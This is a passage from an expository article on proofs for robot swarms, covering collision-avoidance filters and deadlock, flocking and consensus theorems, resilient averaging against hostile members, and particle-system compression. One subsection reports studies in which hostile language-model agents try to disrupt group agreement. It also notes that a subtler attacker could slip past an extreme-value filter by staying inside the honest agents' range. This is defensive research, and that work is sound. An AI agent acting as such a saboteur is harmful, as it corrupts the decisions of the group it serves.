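All these proofs assume that the potential doesn't change over time. If an obstacle moves, the potential at the robot's position can rise even while the robot is heading downhill. Wei and colleagues proved that a robot can still avoid round obstacles that move and follow a moving target with a bounded error, reaching the target if it eventually stops. The robot must know the current position and size of everything, but not the velocities, and it must be able to move much faster than the target and every obstacle. The saddles also move, so in theory one of their dividing lines could sweep across a robot that started well away from it.

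A group of equals can't meet the speed condition, because each robot would have to be much faster than its neighbours. One alternative is to have all the agents descend a single potential that depends on all their positions, as in proofs about flocking. The energy argument then applies to the whole group, but the group may still settle in the wrong arrangement. Another alternative is to prove safety separately, instead of using one function for both the goal and the obstacles.

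### Safety filters

A control barrier function does this. The robot has an ordinary controller that heads for the goal and ignores everyone else. A filter then changes the controller's command as little as possible to keep the robot safe. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, describe the standard version for robots that can set their velocity directly. For two robots a distance r apart, with a required separation D, let

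h = r² − D².

The pair is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive constant. When the robots are far apart, h is large and they may approach quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach, and at h = 0 it is zero.

To see that this is enough, consider the quantity h·eᵃᵗ. Its rate of change is eᵃᵗ(dh/dt + a·h), which the rule keeps at or above zero. It therefore never falls below its starting value, so

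h(t) ≥ h(0)·e⁻ᵃᵗ.

If h starts positive, it stays positive. The two robots may close the gap at no more than a(r² − D²)/(2r). With D = 1 metre and a = 1 per second, this limit is 2.4 metres per second when they are 5 metres apart, 0.75 at 2 metres and about 0.1 at 1.1 metres.

Both robots affect the closing speed, so they share the limit equally. At 2 metres, each may move towards the other at up to 0.375 metres per second. If both stay within this limit, the pair's inequality holds, and neither needs to know the other's planned velocity. A robot with several neighbours has one such limit for each. From the velocities that satisfy all these limits, it picks the one closest to its controller's output. This is a small optimisation problem (a quadratic programme) that a computer can solve many times a second.

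Safety for pairs extends directly to the whole group, because the group is free of collisions exactly when every pair is. If every robot respects its half of every pairwise limit, the group is therefore safe whatever its size. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly defines the group as safe exactly when every agent's neighbourhood is safe. Few global properties can be split into local conditions this way, and connectedness is one that can't, as the alpha algorithm showed.

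The robots also need to sense only their near neighbours. If their top speed is 1 metre per second, the limits in the example can't affect two robots more than 4.24 metres apart.

The guarantee holds only if every robot runs the filter and some velocity satisfies all the limits at once. A robot that stands still obeys its half of the rule, but a faulty one can still drive into it. For robots that can stop instantly, a suitable velocity always exists, because standing still is allowed whenever h is at least zero. Real robots need time to brake, so *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) uses a different h, which compares the closing speed with the fastest speed from which the pair could still stop in the remaining space. If each robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and they have 4 metres to spare, that speed is 4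 metres per second. But a robot among several neighbours may have to brake in several directions at once, and its motors may not manage it. If they can't, the optimisation problem has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Two robots that swap places

Suppose two robots face each other on a line, each with its goal somewhere behind the other. Grover and colleagues proved that neither reaches its goal. Both drive normally until one robot's filter starts to slow it down, and later the other's does the same. Once both filters are active, h shrinks exactly as fast as the rule allows. In the earlier example, if the robots are 2 metres apart at that point, five seconds later they are 1.01 metres apart and moving forward at about 5 millimetres per second. They keep approaching the safe distance ever more slowly and remain stuck there.

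Neither robot moves aside, because each robot's controller outputs a velocity along the line, and the nearest permitted velocity is also along the line. Making one robot more aggressive doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any strengths of the two controllers.

This standstill is called deadlock, and it resembles the trap in front of the gap. Grover and colleagues showed that in deadlock the pull of each robot's goal exactly balances a push from the robots at the safe distance. The filter design has no repulsive potential, but the balance of forces reappears when the safety limits take effect. The filter treats safety as a hard constraint and progress as a preference, so safety takes priority when the two conflict.

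For two robots, the set of deadlocked positions has zero volume, and in practice noise tends to prevent perfect symmetry. Grover and colleagues found that two wheeled robots deadlocked only if they started perfectly aligned. This was so hard to arrange in the laboratory that they tested their remedy by starting the robots in deadlock. Three robots, however, did deadlock in the laboratory, and someone had to free them.

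Larger groups can also lock together in far more ways. Grover and colleagues distinguished these arrangements by which pairs of robots are at the safe distance from each other, and counted 4 for three robots and 18 for four. Their lower bound for N robots is (N + 1)(N − 1)!/2, which is about two million for ten robots.

### Ways out of deadlock

The simplest remedy is a small random push, but the controller that caused the deadlock then takes over again, so the robots aren't guaranteed to stay out of it. Grover and colleagues instead have the robots detect the deadlock and circle around each other at exactly the safe distance until they have swapped sides. Each can then drive to its goal without the distance between them shrinking. They proved that this works for two robots and extended it to three that are all at the safe distance from one another. Ten robots have millions of possible arrangements,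 so designing a separate manoeuvre for each is impractical.

Two papers from late 2026 try to prevent deadlock among robots that keep to fixed paths and change only their speed. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) considers warehouse corridors that cross in one place. A table of numbers sets how strongly each robot should yield to each of the others. When the two numbers for a pair differ, one robot slows down before the safety limit takes effect. The paper derives conditions under which any number of robots stays safe and never deadlocks. Because braking is limited, the robots sometimes can't satisfy the barrier condition exactly, and the proof covers these cases with a larger safety margin. However, the rule is not local, because one central computer collects every robot's state and chooses all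 the accelerations.

Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, do without the central computer, and without any communication. Each agent estimates when it and each neighbour will reach the point where their paths cross. It combines these estimates into a number E, which is positive if the agent seems likely to arrive first and larger if the conflict is more urgent. Its decision z then changes according to

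τ·dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(uE).

A positive z makes the agent speed up and a negative z makes it slow down. The constants τ and ρ set how quickly z responds and fades, and u is an "attention" level that rises as the decision becomes stronger.

Suppose two agents are due to arrive together. E is zero for both, so neither changes speed. If one gains a tiny lead, it speeds up a little and the other slows down, which increases the lead and therefore E. The fading term −ρz cancels this feedback in a mild conflict, but in an urgent one the feedback is stronger, so the tie becomes unstable and the smallest difference determines who goes first. Noise, which only made deadlock unlikely for Grover's pair, can supply that difference here.

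Sinhmar and colleagues proved that agents following this rule keep their distance and clear every conflict in finite time, for any finite number of agents, even if the number changes. The sensing range and settings don't depend on the size of the group. The proof assumes that every agent follows the rule, that there is a limit on how many neighbours each one senses, and that leaders can keep moving at some minimum speed.

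It also excludes head-on encounters. The stretch of path where two agents can conflict extends a distance d/sin α on either side of the crossing point, where d is the required separation and α is the angle between the paths. This distance is d at a right angle, nearly 6d at 10°, and infinite when the paths lie on the same line. Two agents on the same line cannot pass each other by changing speed, so one of them has to plan a new path. The corridor method has the same limitation, because its safety margin grows without bound as the angle between two corridors shrinks. Therefore, neither proof covers the swap that caused the original deadlock.

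### Learned filters and very large groups

Good barrier functions are hard to design by hand for robots with complicated dynamics, so researchers also train neural networks to learn them. The GCBF+ method treats each agent as a node in a graph, linked to the agents within its sensing range. Every agent runs the same network, which turns what that agent senses into a safe action, so the method can work with groups of different sizes.

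*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses GCBF+ to carry out plans in which robots must visit several places in order or by a deadline. The theorem behind GCBF+ has the same form as before: if the learned function satisfies the barrier inequality in every safe state, agents that start in the region it marks as safe never collide. However, training can test the inequality only on sampled states, and the controller enforces it only at regular instants, whereas the theorem assumes continuous time. Because the theorem's premise remains unchecked, the proof does not by itself guarantee that the trained network prevents collisions.

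Test results are mixed. Eappen and colleagues report that an earlier learned planner, combined with a safety filter, handled up to 32 agents, but it gave them similar plans, which made them bunch together, deadlock and sometimes collide. Their central planner spreads the agents out by producing more varied routes. They list it as scaling safely to at least 32 agents and demonstrated it on ten wheeled robots. They left fixed obstacles out of their scaling tests because GCBF+ is known to deadlock around them. Varied routes make crowding less common, but they don't provide a proof that the agents will make progress.

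For much larger swarms, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, apply the barrier idea to the swarm's density instead of to pairs of robots. The constraint might limit crowding in some region, for example. They derive rules for individual agents that match the density-level controller as the swarm becomes very large, and identify conditions under which each agent needs information only from others within communication range. A density limit is a weaker guarantee than a constraint on every pair, since two robots can collide in a region that is nearly empty on average.

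## Proofs that a group agrees or flocks

Unlike freedom from collisions, agreement can't be checked pair by pair. If 37 agents stand in a line and each heads 5° to the left of the one before, every agent nearly agrees with its neighbours, but the first and last agents head in opposite directions. A proof of agreement therefore has to track how information spreads through the whole group. Most such proofs concern one local rule, in which each agent repeatedly averages its own value with those of its neighbours.

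### The Vicsek model

In 1995 Tamás Vicsek and colleagues simulated agents that all move in the plane at the same speed. At each step, every agent turns to the average heading of itself and its neighbours (the agents within a fixed radius), with a small random error. Whole groups came to move in one direction, although no agent led them and each agent's neighbours kept changing. The rule is roughly Reynolds's velocity matching without his other two rules.

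Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, explained this behaviour for the version without random error. They describe the links between neighbours at each step as a graph, which is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of agents. Their theorem applies when time can be divided into consecutive intervals, none longer than some fixed bound, so that the links appearing during each interval together connect the group. All headings then converge to a common value, whatever their starting values, even if the graph is not connected at any single step.

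Suppose agents A, B and C start with headings of 0°, 40° and 80°. A and B are neighbours at odd steps, B and C are neighbours at even steps, and A and C are never neighbours.

| Step | Link | A | B | C | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | A–B | 20 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | B–C | 20 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | A–B | 35 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| 4 | B–C | 35 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 7.5 |

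The range must keep shrinking because each heading after four steps is a weighted average of the three starting headings, and the three averages share most of their weight. A's weights on the starting headings of A, B and C are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. B and C both have weights of 0.3125, 0.3125 and 0.375. All three agents therefore give at least 0.3125 to A's starting heading, 0.3125 to B's and 0.25 to C's. These shared weights add up to 0.875 and contribute the same amount to every heading. The headings can differ only through the remaining 0.125, so the range falls to at most an eighth of its value every four steps. After 40 steps it is less than a billionth of its starting value.

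The general case works the same way. During each interval, every agent's starting heading influences at least one more agent, until it has influenced all of them. With n agents, this takes at most n − 1 intervals. A finite group has only finitely many possible patterns of links, so intervals of bounded length allow only finitely many sets of weights. Even the set that shrinks the range least shrinks it by a definite factor. Jadbabaie and colleagues reached the same conclusion through a 1963 theorem by Jacob Wolfowitz on products of matrices, which also requires a finite set, so they had to bound the length of the intervals.

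The range of the agents' values is a better measure of progress here than an energy function, because it never grows under any averaging rule. Jadbabaie and colleagues found by computer that, for ten agents, no single quadratic energy function decreases under every connected pattern of links.

The theorem treats headings as ordinary numbers, which gives wrong averages near 0°. Two agents heading at 1° and 359° are almost parallel, but their average is 180°, so both turn back. The theorem also leaves out random noise, which matters more. Chen (2014), in *Small noise may diversify collective motion in Vicsek model*, proved that with any amount of noise the group switches between order and disorder infinitely many times. Permanent agreement is therefore impossible with noise, and a proof can only describe how often or for how long the group is aligned.

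### Where the links come from

Connectivity is a global property that the averaging rule does not ensure. The agents' headings determine where they go, their positions determine their neighbours, and their neighbours determine their next headings. Jadbabaie and colleagues avoided analysing this feedback loop by treating the sequence of graphs as given. They acknowledged that agents with a small sensing radius and widely scattered starting positions would probably split into subgroups with different headings. The later paper *Flocking in Fixed and Switching Networks* (2007) covers agents that also attract and repel one another, but guarantees a common velocity only if the network stays connected at all times.

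In *The Convergence of Bird Flocking*, Chazelle (2009) worked out how birds flock given only their starting positions and velocities. In this model, each bird averages its velocity with those of all birds within distance 1, and tiny changes in distance don't break a link. The birds always settle into one or more flocks, each with its own velocity. After a time that grows roughly like n to the power n³, where n is the number of birds, flocks can merge but no longer split.

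The last merger can take far longer, because two flocks on almost parallel courses may take a very long time to meet. Chazelle found starting positions from which n birds need more steps than a tower of powers (2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on) containing log₂(n/2) twos. Taken at face value, the formula for 64 birds gives 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. Chazelle notes that such bounds don't apply to real birds, but they show that a liveness proof can guarantee an event "eventually" even when the wait is too long for the guarantee to be of practical use.

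Another approach is to change the rule so that links don't break. Chazelle credits Ji and Egerstedt with a rule under which connectivity increases over time. A common design treats each link as a spring whose energy becomes infinite at the edge of the sensing range. For a range of 10 and a link of length d, the energy could be d²/(10 − d). If the agents' moves always lower the total energy, no link can reach a length of 10. Two agents form a new link only once they are clearly inside the range, so each new link adds a limited amount of energy.

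This protection works only if the group starts out connected, because the rule preserves links but doesn't find missing agents. The spring's pull is 3 at a distance of 5, 99 at 9 and about 10,000 at 9.9, so a real motor can't always supply it. The links also restrict movement. Two linked robots that pass a wide building on opposite sides will hold each other back even if the group would stay connected without that link, because they can't tell whether it would without information about the whole network.

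### Influence at every distance

Cucker and Smale (2007), in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks*, avoided the assumption about links by letting every bird influence every other, however far apart they are. With distances in suitable units, bird i changes its velocity at the rate

dvᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(vⱼ − vᵢ), where aᵢⱼ = K/(1 + rᵢⱼ²)^β.

Here rᵢⱼ is the distance between birds i and j, K is the overall strength of influence, and β sets how quickly influence fades with distance. Cucker and Smale proved that when β is below 1/2, the velocities converge and the distances stay bounded from every start. Above 1/2, they proved this only for starts in which the velocities are similar enough, given the distances between the birds. *Mono-cluster flocking and uniform-in-time stability of the discrete Motsch-Tadmor model* (2024) notes that later work also counts β = 1/2 as a case that needs no condition on the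 start. The condition for larger β concerns only the starting state, so someone can check it in advance, unlike an assumption about all future graphs.

Two birds on a line show where the threshold comes from. Let x be the gap between them and v the speed at which it widens. If K = 1/2, then

dv/dt = −v/(1 + x²)^β.

The separating speed v is the rate at which the gap x grows, so v falls by 1/(1 + x²)^β per unit increase in x. The most speed the birds can lose is the area under that curve from the starting gap outwards. At large distances the curve falls like 1/x^(2β), so the area is infinite if β is at most 1/2 and finite if β is larger.

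For β = 1 and birds that start at the same point, the area is π/2, or about 1.57. If the birds separate at speed 1, the gap levels off at about 1.56. At speed 2, they slow down only to 0.43 and drift apart forever. For β = 1/2, they always end up flying together, but the final gap is the hyperbolic sine of the starting speed, which is 3.6 for a speed of 2 and about 11,000 for a speed of 10. Convergence from every start therefore doesn't guarantee that the birds stay close together.

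It also requires a rule that isn't strictly local, because each bird needs the velocity of every other bird, however distant. If a sensor has a limited range, influence drops to zero beyond it and the area under the curve is finite again. Two birds that separate fast enough will then move out of range and stop influencing each other, whatever the shape of the curve within range.

The requirement is stricter when communication is unreliable. *Consensus and Flocking under Communication Failures for a Class of Cucker-Smale Systems* (2019) covers links that sometimes fail but still connect the group well enough when averaged over every time window of a fixed length. Its proof requires influence to fade with distance r more slowly than 1/√r, whereas with perfect communication it may fade as fast as 1/r. For agents that all move along parallel lines at different speeds, *Unidirectional Entropic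 Solutions of the Pressureless Euler Alignment System* (2026) proves flocking even if influence vanishes inside a cylinder around each agent, provided that agents outside the cylinder exert enough influence.

### A flock that breaks up and one that does not

Agents that share a velocity may still be too close together or too far apart. *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems* (Olfati-Saber, 2004) therefore presents three algorithms that also control spacing.

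In Algorithm 1, each agent's acceleration has two parts. One is a virtual spacing force like that of Spears and colleagues, with a preferred distance d and, in the simulations, a sensing range of 1.2d. The other matches the agent's velocity to its neighbours' velocities. Olfati-Saber showed that these two parts contain all three of Reynolds's rules.

Olfati-Saber also proved that the velocities converge and that, from almost every start, neighbours settle at distance d from one another. But the theorem assumes that the group stays connected and within some fixed distance of its centre, which fails for typical random starts. In one simulation, 40 agents split into nine small flocks and three single agents, which then moved steadily apart. This happens because the agents' sensing range is limited, so no force acts between two fragments once they are out of range.

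Algorithm 2 adds a shared goal. Each agent also accelerates by

−c₁(q − qᵣ) − c₂(p − pᵣ),

where q and p are its position and velocity, and qᵣ and pᵣ are those of a virtual target. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive. This works like a damped spring that ties every agent to the same moving point.

The proof that the group stays together uses an energy that never rises. The springs store ½c₁ times the sum of the agents' squared distances from the group's centre. The other parts of the energy, from spacing and relative motion, can't be negative, so if the total starts at H₀, no agent can be farther than √(2H₀/c₁) from the centre. This bound holds from any start with finite energy and requires no assumption about links. The velocities also converge, and no agents collide if H₀ is below the energy that a collision requires.

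However, a group can stay within a bounded region and still consist of separate clusters. Olfati-Saber only conjectured that the final network is connected. It was connected in a simulation with 150 scattered agents.

For each obstacle near an agent, Algorithm 3 places a virtual agent at the obstacle's closest point. The virtual agent repels the real one and slides along the obstacle's surface as the real one moves. In simulations, 150 agents split up to pass six round obstacles and then rejoined, and another 150 squeezed through a gap. But a wall or hollow between the agents and their target could still trap them, as with other methods based on potential functions.

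Olfati-Saber concluded that "flocks need no leaders", because each agent can carry its own copy of the virtual target. If all the copies start in the same state and follow the same equations, the agents need no further communication about the target. In the plane, the copies share only the target's two position coordinates, two velocity coordinates and law of motion, however large the group is.

The agents need to share only a little information, but every agent must have it and must know its own position in the same coordinates. Two agents that never sense each other stay together because both follow the same point. They would gather around it even without the forces between neighbours, which mainly provide spacing. Cohesion in Algorithm 2 therefore comes largely from the target in each agent's rule, and little of it comes from interaction. It also requires every agent's copy of the target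 to stay the same. If half the agents had a target that moved at a different velocity, the springs would pull the group apart.

### One member that refuses to update

Suppose that in the earlier three-agent example, A keeps its heading of 0° instead of averaging, while B and C still follow the rule. B and C are both at 50° after two steps, 37.5° after four, and below 4° after twenty. They are converging to 0°, and would converge to 200° if A had kept that heading instead.

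Jadbabaie and colleagues had proved this as a positive result: an agent with a fixed heading can lead the whole group, provided that links connect everyone, including the leader, over repeated bounded intervals. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, treated it as a vulnerability, since a faulty or hostile member can do the same. Their remedy, called W-MSR (for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced"), builds on older algorithms that ignore extreme values. A designer first chooses F, the largest number of hostile agents the group should withstand. At each step, a normal agent

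1. collects its neighbours' values and sorts them;
2. discards the F largest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F, and does the same with the smallest values below its own;
3. moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

For example, suppose F = 1 and an agent at 5 receives 4, 6, 7 and 1,000. It discards 4 and 1,000, then moves to 6, the equally weighted average of 5, 6 and 7.

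The safety half of the guarantee holds on any network. Suppose an agent kept a hostile value higher than every normal agent's value. It must have discarded F others at least as high, so there would be at least F + 1 hostile agents, more than the assumed maximum of F. The same argument applies to low values. Normal agents' values therefore never leave the range of their starting values. If those starting values are widely spread, hostile agents can still influence where in that range the group ends up.

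Agreement also depends on the network. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to every other agent in its own group and to exactly two in the other. Suppose one group starts at 0, the other at 10, and F = 2. Each agent discards both values from the other group as extreme, so no agent ever changes its value, even though none is hostile. By the usual measure this network is well connected, since disconnecting it requires removing at least five agents.

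LeBlanc and colleagues proved that, on a fixed network with at most F hostile agents, each sending the same value to all its neighbours, normal agents reach agreement from every start if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, the agents with at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group either number at least F + 1 or include everyone in one of the groups. Since at most F agents are hostile, at least one of these agents is normal. It discards at most F values on each side, so it keeps at least one value from outside its group, which draws it away from the group.

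Like connectivity, robustness is a global property that the rule assumes but doesn't produce. It is harder to check than connectivity, since a direct test on 20 agents has to examine about 1.7 billion pairs of groups. If the agents move, the links have to meet the condition repeatedly. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025), which applies W-MSR to teams of robots, relies on the result that robustness at all times is sufficient.

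Other recent papers try to make the condition easier to meet or do without it. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to build networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links. In *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025), agents pass on messages from beyond their immediate neighbours, which allows sparser networks but requires more communication. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) gives an algorithm for groups that follow leaders on a network that isn't robust enough. It guarantees that some of the normal followers agree, though not necessarily all.

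### Agreement among language models

These theorems assume that normal agents follow an exact rule. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 language models, which received the rule only as an instruction in words. They asked each group to settle on one of its members' starting numbers, which were between 0 and 50. Every agent could see every other agent's proposals, and none had a reason to prefer any number.

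Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent for groups of four to 33.3 per cent for groups of sixteen. The larger of the two models did much better than the smaller (67.4 against 15.8 per cent), and better still when the prompt didn't mention possible saboteurs. In most failed runs, the group ran out of time without agreeing, which is a failure of liveness. Adding hostile agents made this more common but rarely led the group to a wrong value.

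Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether discarding extreme values helps agents agree. They used 15 honest agents and a varying number of hostile ones, all linked to one another. In classical theory, a suitable algorithm can secure agreement in such a network if fewer than a third of all agents are hostile, which here allows up to seven. Without filtering, the groups often failed to agree with only two hostile agents. When they removed the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, nearly all runs succeeded. One test had ten runs per setting, and the filter removed six values from each end although there were only zero, two or four hostile agents. All the filtered groups agreed, compared with 60, 30 and 20 per cent of the unfiltered ones respectively.

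This is good evidence that the filter is useful, but it isn't a proof about the models, because the theorem covers agents that compute a specified average of the remaining values, and a language model can propose any number. The attack was also easy to stop, because the hostile agents pushed towards the two ends of the scale, and the filter removes extreme values. The filter kept working even with more hostile agents than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas point out that a subtler attacker could evade it by staying within the honest agents' range. Both teams used small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so their success rates are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

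Most tasks for language models don't have numerical answers. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), some agents therefore write answers and others score them. The system combines the scores by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the scores. A hostile minority can't move this point arbitrarily far. This protects the result as long as most evaluators are honest, but not if the honest ones all make the same mistake.

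## Statistical proofs for large populations

Randomness made agreement harder to prove, since any amount of noise keeps a Vicsek flock from aligning permanently. But a designer can make a group easier to prove things about by deliberately adding randomness to the local rule. If agents only make moves that improve their arrangement, they may get stuck in one that no single move improves, so where they end up depends on where they started. Letting them sometimes make moves that worsen the arrangement allows them to get out. If the designer chooses the odds of each move well, the starting arrangement eventually stops mattering, and one formula gives the long-run probability of every arrangement, so properties of the group can be proved by counting arrangements.

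### The compression algorithm

Cannon, Daymude and colleagues (2016), in *A Markov Chain Algorithm for Compression in Self-Organizing Particle Systems*, used this approach to gather very simple robots, which they call particles, into a compact cluster. The particles occupy points of a triangular lattice, at most one to a point, and each point has six neighbouring points. The particles have no leader, no compass and no estimate of the group's size. The designer sets a single number, the bias λ. At each step:

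1. A randomly chosen particle picks one of the six neighbouring points at random. If that point is occupied, nothing happens.
2. The particle counts its current neighbours, e, and the neighbours it would have at the new point, e′.
3. It checks some local conditions that keep the group in one piece.
4. If they hold, it moves with probability λ^(e′ − e), or with certainty if that number is 1 or more.

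For example, suppose λ = 4 and a particle in the flat top row of a cluster has four neighbours, one on each side and two below. It picks the empty point to its upper right, where it would touch only its right-hand neighbour. It would lose three contacts by moving there, so it moves with probability 4⁻³, or 1/64. The reverse move would gain three contacts, so it would always go ahead.

In a group of 100, the chance that the next step is this outward move is 1/100 × 1/6 × 1/64, or 1 in 38,400. If the particle is already outside, the chance that the next step brings it back is 1 in 600. Now suppose the arrangement with the particle inside is 64 times as probable as the one with it outside. Then moves between the two are equally frequent in both directions, and neither arrangement gains probability from the other. This is called detailed balance. It holds for every pair of arrangements one move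 apart if each arrangement's probability is proportional to

λ^(number of contacts in the whole group).

A distribution that balances every pair of arrangements stays the same from step to step. Cannon and colleagues also proved that the permitted moves can turn any connected arrangement without holes into any other. This makes the distribution the only stable one, and the group approaches it from every connected start. No particle needs to count the whole group's contacts, because a move changes only the moving particle's contacts and all the others cancel out of the ratio.

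For n particles in a connected group without holes, the number of contacts is 3n − 3 minus the perimeter, so arrangements with more contacts have shorter perimeters.

### How local checks keep the group connected

The alpha algorithm could split a swarm because a robot's count of neighbours doesn't reveal whether they are connected to everyone else. The checks in step 3 also look at how the neighbours touch one another. A particle may move in either of two situations:

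- At least one particle touches both the old and the new point, and every other particle around the two points connects to such a shared neighbour through particles that also lie around them. The mover stays in contact with the shared neighbour, and through it with everyone.
- No particle touches both points, but the mover's old neighbours connect to one another without it, and so do its new neighbours, of which there is at least one. Any chain of contacts that ran through the mover can then take a detour.

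Connectedness is therefore an invariant. A further check stops a particle with five neighbours from moving, because its move would leave a hole. Existing holes eventually disappear.

These checks rule out some safe moves. In a ring one particle wide, for example, a particle whose two neighbours lie on opposite sides can't step out, because it can't detect that the rest of the ring would still hold the group together.

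The proof treats moves as happening one at a time. To justify this, Cannon and colleagues have each particle activate after random, exponentially distributed delays and stretch into the new point before committing to the move. One bit of memory prevents neighbouring moves from interfering.

### What the theorems guarantee

A preference for contact may not by itself produce a compact cluster, because long, straggling arrangements, though individually less probable, far outnumber compact ones. Cannon and colleagues used a known result about paths on the hexagonal lattice to show that the number of arrangements with perimeter k grows no faster than roughly (2 + √2)ᵏ, or about 3.41ᵏ. Each of these arrangements has a probability proportional to λ⁻ᵏ. If λ is above 3.41, this probability falls faster with k than the number of arrangements grows, so long perimeters are unlikely overall.

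For any λ above 2 + √2, they proved that a large enough group in its long-run distribution has a perimeter of at most α times the minimum, for some constant α. The probability of failure is below ζ^√n, where ζ is a constant less than 1, so making the group four times as large squares the bound. To guarantee a particular α, the designer needs

λ > (2 + √2)^(α/(α − 1)).

The theorem guarantees a perimeter within twice the minimum only when λ is above 11.7. At λ = 4, it guarantees only a factor of about 8.8. For 100 particles, the minimum perimeter is 32, so the guaranteed limit is about 280. Even a straight line has a perimeter of only 198, so the theorem rules out no arrangement at this size. In simulation, however, 100 particles that started in a line formed a compact cluster within 5 million steps at λ = 4.

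Cannon and colleagues also proved an opposite result for any λ below 2.17, where the perimeter of a large group is, with high probability, at least some fixed fraction of the maximum. At λ = 2, the 100 simulated particles were still spread out after 20 million steps, although their rule favoured contact. The 2.17 figure comes from a computer count of the about 2.4 × 10³³ connected shapes without holes that 50 particles can form.

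Neither theorem applies between 2.17 and 3.41. Cannon and colleagues conjecture that a single critical value in this range separates the two behaviours. Unlike the force-balance prediction for the Spears lattice, their theorems prove that both behaviours occur, but they don't give the value at which one changes to the other.

### How long it takes

The theorems describe long-run behaviour, but nobody has proved a useful bound on how long the system takes to reach it. In simulations, doubling the number of particles multiplied the steps needed by about ten, and Cannon and colleagues conjecture that the number of steps for n particles grows between n³ and n⁴. If the tenfold pattern continues, 1,600 particles would need about 50 billion steps, 10,000 times as many as 100 particles. That is 31 million steps per particle, compared with 50,000 in the smaller system. Raising λ tightens the guaranteed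 cluster but also slows its formation, because particles then rarely make moves that lose neighbours.

The difficulty resembles an old open problem about the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a lattice whose points each have one of two states and tend to match their neighbours. *Fast and Slow Mixing of the Kawasaki Dynamics on Bounded-Degree Graphs* (2024) proves that a related process with a fixed number of particles reaches its long-run distribution quickly for some settings and slowly for others.

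Compression might also appear long before the group reaches that distribution. *Improved rapid phase ordering for Ising dynamics on random regular graphs* (2026) proves a similar result for magnets on random networks. If most points start in the same state, the system settles into the matching ordered phase in time proportional to log n, even though crossing to the opposite phase may take exponentially long. This makes early compression more plausible, but particles on a lattice have to travel, whereas the points of a random network change state in place.

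### Robots with magnets and no computer

*Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (Li, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) drops two requirements that very simple robots can't meet. Its particles may separate and don't count the neighbours at a new point before moving there. A particle with n neighbours moves to an empty point with probability λ⁻ⁿ. In the earlier example, the outward move now has probability 1/256 and the return move 1/4. The ratio is still 64, so detailed balance gives the same formula for the long-run distribution.

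The gap between the proved ranges is wider than before. In a bounded region, a large group gathers with high probability if λ is above 5.66 and stays dispersed if λ is between 0.98 and 1.02.

Li and colleagues then built robots that follow the rule mechanically, without a processor or any communication. A motor vibrates each robot on a set of brushes, which drives it in rough circles. Loose magnets around its edge turn so that they always attract other robots. A robot with more neighbours is held by more magnets and breaks away less often. A group of 30 robots stayed dispersed when the magnets' pull equalled the weight of 5 grams, and gathered when it equalled the weight of 19 grams. In detailed simulations of the robots, the value of λ that best described their movements rose exponentially with magnet strength.

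The theorem doesn't strictly cover these robots. Detailed balance requires every move to have a matching reverse move, but a robot driving in circles doesn't retrace its path. This affects the shape of the clusters. In theory, the perimeter of a compact cluster grows with the square root of its size, so a cluster four times as large has twice the perimeter. In simulations of 400 robots, the exponent was 0.66 instead of 0.5, so a cluster four times as large has about 2.5 times the perimeter. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the circular motion and partly to the walls and the limited size of the group.

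They also tested whether a cluster could move an object. Over 12 minutes, robots with strong magnets moved a 60-gram box a median of 7.9 centimetres, compared with 0.9 centimetres for robots with weak magnets. But in 24 of 100 simulations with strong magnets, the robots gathered somewhere else and never touched the object. These runs failed at the task even though they satisfied the property in the theorem. Switching off the attraction from time to time, so that the cluster dissolved and formed again, raised the success rate.

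### Other behaviours from the same method

The method works for any goal that a designer can express as an energy, as long as each particle can compute how its own move changes that energy. *A Stochastic Approach to Shortcut Bridging in Programmable Matter* (2017) uses it to form bridges like those some ants build, with the same connectivity checks and threshold of 2 + √2. *A Local Stochastic Algorithm for Separation in Heterogeneous Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (2018) uses it to make particles of two colours separate or mix. In Oh's *Foraging in Particle Systems via Self-Induced Phase Changes* (2022), particles gather around food and disperse when it disappears, as often as necessary.

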